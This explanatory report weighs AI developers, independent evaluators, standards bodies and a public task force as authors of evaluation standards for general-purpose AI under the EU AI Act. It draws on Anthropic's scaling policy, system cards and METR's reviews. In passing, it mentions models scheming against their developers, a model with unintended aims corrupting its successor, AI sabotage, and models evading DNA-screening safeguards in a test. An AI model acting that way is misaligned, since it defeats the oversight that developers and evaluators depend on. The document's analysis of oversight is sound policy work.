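# Who should set evaluation standards for general-purpose AI models?

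## What an evaluation standard is and why its author matters

An evaluation standard for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models is an agreed document that sets out how testers must design, run, report or judge tests of those models. Companies use test results to decide when to release a model and which safeguards to add. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, obliges providers of the most capable models to test them by "standardised" methods, but no official European standard for this testing exists yet. The companies that build the models could write one, as could the outside organisations that test them, the European or international standards bodies, or a new public task force that some researchers have proposed.

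A GPAI model can perform many tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples. The law itself puts extra duties on GPAI models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

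An evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One form is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Another is the human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A third is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. An evaluation standard specifies what a benchmark leaves open, including how many tasks are enough, how hard the tester should work to get the model's best performance, and what the tester has to publish.

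### Writing, building, running and judging

Discussions of who should "set the tests" for AI often conflate four jobs that different people can do. For example, to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, someone first writes a standard, which might require a minimum number of tasks, advice from biologists and a stated margin of error. Someone builds a test that meets those requirements, and an evaluator runs it on a particular model. Someone then judges whether the result is bad enough to delay the model's release.

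EU law already assigns most of this work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at RAND and the think tank Interface, lists at least three parties that may run evaluations under the Act: the provider, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models), and independent experts acting for the AI Office. The provider judges its own results first, and the AI Office can later disagree. Anyone with the skill can build a test, but it is still not settled who writes the standard.

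Names add to the confusion. The "Task Standard" from METR, an independent evaluator, is a common format for packaging tasks so that other people can run them. Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), is software for running tests and scoring the answers. Both make testing easier, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

A company that writes the rules, builds the test, runs it and judges the result has nobody checking it at any step. It has much less room to flatter its model when it runs tests under rules that others wrote. One can therefore object to developers writing the rules and still want them to run the tests, because they know the model best.

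### What a standard can fix

As a starting point, Paskov and colleagues propose four aims for evaluation standards: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. They also want the task force, but the aims come largely from ordinary research methods, and a supporter of any other candidate could adopt them.

Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method. Researchers have obtained substantially different results by rewording benchmark questions or changing the structure of the evaluation. Even with the wording fixed, one researcher got noisy results over ten runs of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Without enough statistical power, an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability or report one that the model doesn't have.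 A standard can specify the sample sizes, random seeds (the starting values that control chance in a computer run) and statistical tests that evaluators must use. It can also require evidence that the test questions did not leak into the model's training data.

External validity is the extent to which the result holds outside the test. The main issue here is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose weights Meta released publicly. Meta tested how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content. But users can cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further), and Meta's test did not allow for this. Regulators could therefore learn little from the result about the modified copies that a malicious user would run.

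A standard could set a minimum level of elicitation effort, including fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A minimum seems necessary because effort costs money and a provider that hopes for a low score on a dangerous ability has little reason to try hard. Elicitation also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. An outsider who can only send ordinary queries cannot fine-tune the model or study a version without its safeguards. Paskov and colleagues recommend that providers grant both kinds of access and report the staff hours and calendar time each evaluation took, which would at least show readers how hard the testers tried.

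Reproducibility means somebody else can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. It requires records of the method, hardware and software, and some release of the questions and the model's answers. Releasing the questions can weaken internal validity, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Paskov and colleagues ask for "secure release", which leaves the standard's author to decide who may see the questions. They accept that reproducibility will not suit every evaluation, but want evaluators to justify its absence.

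The last aim is portability, which means that different organisations can run the same evaluation on different models and machines without rebuilding it. This matters in the EU because the AI Office may want to repeat a provider's test. Paskov and colleagues envision nearly "plug and play" software that lets one evaluator combine its own elicitation methods with another's tasks.

All four aims concern the quality of the evidence, not what score should stop a release. A threshold for action depends on how much risk people are willing to bear and what they would give up to avoid it, and they cannot settle those questions with better statistics. The standard's author could include thresholds or leave them to regulators and companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading developers, have written such thresholds into their own safety policies.

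### A score of 60% on 198 questions

Even after everyone has agreed on a threshold, the standard can decide the outcome. Suppose a model answers 119 of 198 questions correctly, a score of 60%. (GPQA's most difficult subset, known as Diamond, has 198 questions.) Treat the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and suppose that the model answers each correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* questions, the standard error of the score is:

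√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.60 × 0.40/198) ≈ 0.035

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this figure, or 0.068 (about 7 percentage points), so the data are compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 67%.

Suppose the pass mark is 65%, and models that reach it count as having a dangerous skill, so their providers must add safeguards. Whether this model has reached the mark depends on how the standard treats uncertainty.

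| Rule in the standard | Correct answers that trigger safeguards | Outcome for 119 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself must reach 65% | 129 or more | No new safeguards |
| The whole 95% range must lie above 65% | 142 or more | No new safeguards |
| Any part of the 95% range reaches 65% | 116 or more | Safeguards required |

The three rules disagree on every result from 116 to 141 correct answers, and the data don't show which rule is right. A rule that demands strong proof of danger protects the provider from false alarms but exposes the public to harm when a dangerous model passes. The most cautious rule protects the public at the provider's expense. Using the raw score isn't neutral either, because a model with a true rate of exactly 65% would get 119 or fewer answers right roughly one time in twelve.

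A longer test leaves less room for dispute. At a score of 60%, about 370 questions reduce the margin of error to 5 points, and about 2,300 reduce it to 2. But good questions on dangerous subjects take experts a long time to write, so an author who asks for thousands may be asking for a test that is impractical to build. Repeating the same 198 questions averages out the variation in the model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of questions. The 7-point margin also covers only chance. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, which would lower the score, or leaked questions, which would raise it.

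### The legal hook in the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must include and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The quotation is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's full text of the Act as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that the regulation did not change Article 55.

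The Act gives providers several ways to show that they have met the duty in Article 55, which does not specify a protocol or who should write one.

| Route | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice (Articles 55 and 56) | Providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard appears | Available |
| Harmonised standard (Articles 40 and 55) | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No request from the Commission as of October |
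| Common specifications (Article 41) | Presumption of conformity for the duties they cover | Not available without an earlier request for a standard |
| The provider's own method (Article 55) | The provider must show that it is adequate, and the Commission assesses it | Available |

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. It appeals to providers because following it gives them a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, public authorities would then have to prove that a provider does not conform. Whoever writes a harmonised standard on evaluation would thus largely decide what counts as adequate testing in the EU, and under Article 55 providers could no longer rely on the Code of Practice once that standard was published.

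The Code is a voluntary document, and the Commission has endorsed it. Its legal weight is smaller, and the 2026 amendment made that plainer. Article 56 used to let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the Union. The amendment removed this power, and its recital 41 explains that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes its assessment. (Article 55 still mentions an "approved" code, a word that seems to have survived from the earlier scheme.)

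Common specifications are rules that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41 allows them only after the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and the process has failed, for instance because the standards bodies refused the request or missed the deadline. There must also be no prospect of a suitable standard within a reasonable period. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for GPAI models by October 2026, so it could not adopt common specifications for them. As another fallback, Article 56 says the Commission may set common rules for the Article 55 duties directly if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

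The amendment also added a passage to Article 40 about standards that serve both the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and the EU's older product-safety laws. Osborne Clarke's lawyers thought it unclear whether the new passage replaced only the first part of the existing paragraph or all of it. Either reading would replace the text that requires the Commission to request standards for GPAI models, "as applicable". In the official text, however, the passage "is added" and replaces nothing, so that duty appears to stand. The Act sets no deadline for the request beyond "without undue delay".

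This became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied to GPAI providers for a year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

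The office has few people for the work; its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Until a standard exists, officials have to decide case by case whether a provider that ignores the Code has tested its model well enough.

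### The candidates and the three criteria

The companies that build the models are the obvious first candidates, since they already write testing rules for themselves. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models that they did not develop. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European bodies that can produce harmonised standards, write AI standards through JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. The international bodies ISO and IEC also have a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, and CEN can adopt ISO's texts as European standards under existing agreements. Paskov and colleagues considered all of these and preferred a task force of independent researchers inside the institutions that the AI Act created. Under every option, the European Commission decides whether to request a standard and whether to cite the result.

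Three criteria serve to compare them: legitimacy, speed and expertise.

Legitimacy has three parts. Independence means that the author gains nothing from a lenient rule or a harsh one. Representation means that the people who bear the risks have a say alongside the people who sell the models, and Article 40 calls for "a balanced representation of interests" in standard-setting. Accountability means that outsiders can question the author's decisions and get them changed. Legitimacy matters even for a technical document because, as the 198 questions show, choosing among the three rules means choosing who bears the consequences of mistakes.

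Speed includes both how long an organisation takes to publish a first text and how long it takes to make each revision. An organisation may take years to agree on a document and then amend it quickly, or publish early and never revise it. Revision speed may matter more in the long run, because models gain new abilities, sometimes abruptly, and benchmarks lose value as their questions leak into training data. Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigid standard could do harm, and suggest updating it about every twelve months, or sooner if experts raise an alarm.

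Expertise requires both skill and access to models. The skills include statistics, elicitation and knowledge of the subject under test, such as virology or computer security. Access matters for the standard's author as well as the tester, because someone who has never fine-tuned an advanced model or read its internal reasoning will struggle to specify how much effort a fair test requires. A university group may have excellent statisticians but only the access of a paying customer, while developers have the fullest access but also the most to lose from a strict standard.

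## The case for the companies that build the models

Developers already decide most of the details of testing. In a safety framework, a company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. It publishes a system card with each new model, giving the test results and the decisions that followed. Some developers also write joint technical papers on testing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's members are not bound by these papers.

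Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed framework. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. For each danger, Anthropic defines a threshold in words and lists the safeguards it plans for models that cross it. The company also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The report needs approval from the board and an oversight trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rival models already pose.

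### Knowledge, cost and speed

Developers can study a model in ways that few outsiders can. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals would otherwise have lowered some scores and hidden what the model could do. Anthropic also had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its own researchers. The most important evidence was its staff's experience of using the model every day before release, which an outsider could not get without the company's help.

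*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, notes that AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models, so they should arguably pay most of the cost of testing them. It lists expertise and cost-effectiveness as advantages of company-built tests, and a conflict of interest and weaker outside oversight as disadvantages. When a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whoever can build one fastest do so. The memo covers who should build tests rather than who should write the standard, but someone who has built many tests is more likely to know which requirements are practical.

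Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". After a complete rewrite in February 2026, it issued four revisions in 134 days. The company defends this flexibility by arguing that "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations" will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If that is right, a formal standard that names particular tests could soon require the wrong ones.

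The Mythos 5.1 system card describes several changes to Anthropic's tests. Anthropic no longer runs a set of automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire a test in which models try to evade the safety screening of DNA orders, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in reality. It also added new measures to a biology test after finding that they distinguished between recent models better than the old ones did. If a standards committee had written these tests into a standard, it would have had to revise the standard for each change.

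But a company can rewrite its policy every few weeks without producing new tests as often. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR said that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for new biological weapons in May 2026.

### From threat model to decision

Suppose a well-funded group wants to use a model to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic reasons that the main barrier to this today is scarce human expertise, which perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have. A model crosses the company's higher biology threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for one of those specialists. Anthropic's policy adds some detail in footnotes. The group might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. (A lower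 threshold, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having crossed it.)

Nobody can safely test this by building the weapon, so Anthropic uses substitute tests. In one, experts work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. In another, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The company also runs two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology firm.

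| Test for CB-2 | Mark that Anthropic set in advance | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help (0 to 4) | None | Median of 2 from biologists; nobody gave a 4 |
| Biologists plan a crop defence | None | Graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists |
| Predict and design RNA sequences | Beat 75% of human participants; beat the best one | Passed the first mark |
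| Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | Beat a standard protein model | Passed |

The RNA test shows what a developer and a partner can build together. Dyno has given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market since 2018, so Anthropic can compare the model with skilled humans. The sequences are unpublished and therefore unlikely to be in the model's training data. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of computing time, a limit of one million tokens (small pieces of text) and eight attempts. Few published tests describe their conditions in this much detail, and a formal standard could require developers to report each of these items.

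Mythos 5.1 did well on both automated tests, and Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The company considered the scores, which could not have settled the question alone, but based its decision on weaknesses that experts had observed. The model rarely produced ideas the experts considered new, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and presented guesses as firm estimates.

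Anthropic disclosed a problem with this evidence. The experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, and the company suspects that the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold were somewhat worse in that version. Anthropic saw similar failings in the final model and considered the results relevant, but it lowered its confidence slightly. A standard could have required experts to test a version closer to the released model.

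Anthropic also restricted access to advanced biology help for Mythos 5.1, although it had not placed the model above CB-2. On 22 September it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it also placed below CB-2 and released with expanded biology safeguards. Wider restrictions of this kind are the main safeguard the company plans for models above the threshold, so mistakenly placing a model below it would probably do less harm than it first seems. However, Anthropic adopted these precautions voluntarily and could reverse them.

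### The November judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is for approved organisations, while everyone else can use Fable, the same underlying model with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agreed with the decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two planning exercises in the system card. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But no report had scored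 more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz considered this a modest improvement but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". This is a fair question because the estimate of saved time rose by almost 80% between the two models, and an outsider cannot tell whether an estimate of 20 or 40 days would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz describes such decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", but concedes that they are good most of the time.

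A more serious doubt is whether Anthropic's method would catch a major advance before it happened. Mowshowitz is not convinced it would, and he expects that at some point a model will bring a step change or someone will find a way around the weaknesses of existing models. The Mythos 5.1 results partly support this worry. Anthropic found that better prompts and supporting software partly corrected the model's failings, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. If a user discovered a much better technique after release, a decision based on those failings could therefore become out of date, even if it was right when the company made it.

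A fixed pass mark would answer the question about numbers but not the doubt about timing, and it could also be wrong. If Anthropic had treated the first marks on its two automated tests as the threshold, Mythos 5.1 would have crossed CB-2 in September, although experts found that it could not do a leading specialist's work. That is a real argument for letting the company use discretion, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement.

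Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, for the automation of AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress, and another is for a model to fully automate AI research. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In a summary for the system card, METR (2026) also thought full automation unlikely, but that doesn't settle whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Because the estimate is so close to 2, the answer depends on how progress is measured and how much uncertainty is acceptable, and under Anthropic's policy its own executives decide both.

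### When the company changes its own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses, which it recorded in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques", such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

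This may have been a sensible change, because hurried elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. But Anthropic both missed the deadline and decided that it was too short. If someone else had written the rule, Anthropic would have had to persuade them to change it.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. An earlier version had tied the release of a model past a threshold to having the required safeguards in place. The new policy promises less about what the company will do by itself. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also promised more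 transparency and accountability, and the new policy does add the Risk Reports and outside review of some of them.

In May 2026 Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold itself, according to the log, "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording took effect on 26 May, two days before the company published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic fitted the rule to a model. Readers can see what changed, because Anthropic published a marked-up comparison with the previous version and included a section on the change in its August *Risk Report* (2026), but they had no formal way to object beforehand.

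### Whether company practice amounts to a standard

Anthropic's policy is only a partial evaluation standard. It sets rules in advance for some of the reporting and for who makes the decision, but deliberately leaves the choice of tests open. The system cards describe the chosen tests only after testing is over, and they don't commit the company to using the same methods for the next model.

Even one company's results can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with images, and the order of two models changed:

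| Model | Score with the old software | Score with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and both models scored far above the expert average of 0.221. The change did not affect its safety decision. But if one company reported 0.55 and another 0.59, a reader could not tell whether the second model was better at virology or the second company had used different software.

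Comparisons between companies are also difficult. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and neither has to adopt Anthropic's definition of a world-leading specialist, its rating scale or its limit of one million tokens. A developer that allowed one attempt instead of eight could report a lower best score for an equally capable model. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment, and describes this as a cost of the flexibility it wants.

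Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to calling such practice a standard. They argue that a standard in the usual sense is technical, rests on consensus, and gets its authority from subject experts and often from a recognised body. In other fields, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it, whereas AI companies start with evaluations, which then take the place of an agreed standard in public debate.

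Abdu and Jacobs argue that this gives companies authority they have not earned. If an evaluation is as legitimate as a standard, its makers must be as qualified as the people who set standards, so a company can present its own tests as proof of expertise in a whole area of policy. They cite OpenAI, which calls itself a leader in safety and gives child protection, bias and elections as examples. These subjects involve moral and political choices, and people who know how to build models have no special authority over them. Because there is no agreement on which test suits which purpose, companies can also choose the tests that serve them.

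This is a strong argument against calling the tests "standards" but a weaker one against the tests themselves. Abdu and Jacobs do not show that a particular biology test is badly designed, and a company can run an excellent test without any consensus behind it. Their point applies most clearly to thresholds, such as the choice of COVID-19 as the measure of harm for CB-2. That choice is a decision about which catastrophes deserve extra protection, and biologists cannot make it for everyone else.

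Defenders of the companies can reply that industry practice has often come before formal standards. Abdu and Jacobs themselves describe how small groups of private firms began writing standards together around the 1980s, and worked faster because they skipped wider consultation. Abdu and Jacobs also mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules and asks only for "rough consensus". On this view, the developers are doing the early work that a later standard will need, and writing one before they have learned which methods work would be premature.

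The history supports only part of this reply. Those groups of firms at least agreed on a common text, whereas AI companies have separate frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum could play a similar role if its members adopted binding rules on, say, elicitation and reporting. Weak tests for dangerous abilities are also harder to notice than bad formats for connecting products, which customers complain about when the products fail to connect. If firms agree on a weak test, the models pass and nothing seems wrong until someone misuses one.

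Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could review those arguments under voluntary agreements until governments arrange such oversight.

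## The case for independent evaluators

Several organisations already do some of the work that Anthropic would give to third parties. METR, a nonprofit, tests how much advanced models can do on their own and how far they speed up AI research. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio tests models for biological dangers. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds software for doing so. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and publishes scores for many companies' models.

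Commercial firms have begun to join them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

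### How an evaluation comes about

Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators usually negotiate a private contract with each developer and that outsiders rarely see the terms. METR's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes one such arrangement. METR received no payment. Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview a member of staff. METR could also query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days, during which it ran a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended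 research and write a report. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to embed outside evaluators, giving them roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work with this level of access. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's November agreements but thought they fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

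### What outsiders can offer

Unlike an outside evaluator, a developer loses money when a failed test delays its model's release, although the evaluator may depend on the developer for access or income. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, warned at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies that write and grade their own tests can produce biased results. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, consider this risk especially high for general-purpose AI models because the tester has so much discretion over the method.

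Evaluators also work with more than one developer. METR, for example, has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that gives two companies' models the same test can keep the software, time limit and number of attempts constant so that readers can compare the results. The evaluator also learns which requirements are practical at more than one company.

Evaluators have learned from experience when to test as well as how. Until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with unintended aims could try to corrupt its successor during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model,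 and evaluators cannot judge those controls by testing the model alone. A standard-setter who had only tested finished models might require testing too late.

Evaluators can also contradict a developer in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee with the same doubts could have raised them internally, but the public would probably not have heard them.

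Independent evaluators are freer to publish their conclusions than their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but nobody outside the two organizations could repeat the analysis.

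Another reason for evaluators to write rules is that developers are already writing them. OpenAI has published recommendations for third-party evaluations and hopes they will inform emerging standards. If evaluators do not write their own rules, they could end up following ones written by the companies they test.

### A four-week search

In March 2025, while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, Soder and Oueslati published a position statement with Interface arguing that the Code should require outside assessment of every GPAI model before release. A provider would be exempt only if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Soder and Oueslati expected the guaranteed demand to bring new evaluators into the market, which had few at the time.

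Soder and Oueslati argue mainly by comparison with other products. EU law already requires third parties to assess syringes and boilers, and very large online platforms undergo an outside audit every year under the Digital Services Act. They also think that outside assessment would help small European firms. A carmaker can demand proof of safety from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept that company's terms. Without an independent assessment, the start-up takes on legal risks that it cannot measure. The cost of an assessment would be small for a provider that spends millions or billions on training.

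The final Code, published in July 2025, contains a similar exemption. A provider may go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a suitable one. A provider that decides for itself who is suitable can reject every candidate and still use the exemption, which is why Soder and Oueslati also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators.

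None of this gives evaluators the right to write the standard. Soder was also among the researchers, including Paskov, who proposed a public task force to write it.

### From a file format to terms of engagement

Evaluators have nevertheless written several standards for their own work. METR's Task Standard, a format for packaging tasks, was an early one. Paskov and colleagues treat it and Vivaria, METR's platform for running tests, as a starting point for portability. Evaluators' more recent standards deal mostly with people and contracts.

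The main example is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the document to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and a checklist. It covers several matters:

- **Control.** The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
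- **Payment.** The evaluator's pay must not depend on the result.
- **Method.** The evaluator chooses its own measures and decides what counts as success or failure, and does not merely confirm the developer's approach.
- **Disclosure.** The evaluator must report potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence and any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The checklist is useful because a reader can see which questions an evaluator answered and how.

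Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist's questions are too narrow. One covers whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. During METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source, but no specific question on the checklist covered them.

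Other fields have closed this gap. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and the Forum could add a similar period in one sentence. AEF-1 does include a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, but that duty relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, and a checklist is supposed to reduce that reliance.

AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling the evaluator that tests its models, but does not expressly forbid control by the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their clinical guidelines. A panel member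 with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion may speak but may not vote on the related recommendations.

The move towards embedded evaluators led to a second document. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks every leading developer to accept five conditions:

| Subject | What the letter asks for |
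|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control, and developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them |
| Range of views | Each developer embeds several organisations and lets them disclose where they disagree |
| Transparency | Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process |
| Retaliation | Developers do not punish unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive them |
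| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing the same work would see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders |

The letter goes beyond AEF-1 in several places, but much depends on how it is interpreted. It lets developers redact information to protect intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that this covers its cuts to METR's October assessment, since the company said it wanted to keep useful secrets from competitors. If so, a developer could meet the letter's terms and still withhold most of the important evidence.

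In Apollo Research's own proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states why it believes a model is safe, and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove those claims. This gives the evaluator a clear question to answer and makes the result clear to readers. However, an evaluator who checks only the developer's claims could miss a danger that those claims don't cover. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a developer's claims and also judge its systems against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

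### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest evaluator can leave readers with the wrong impression. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that correctly finds a company's main product safe while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. An audit's result may also no longer apply if the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far they can rely on it.

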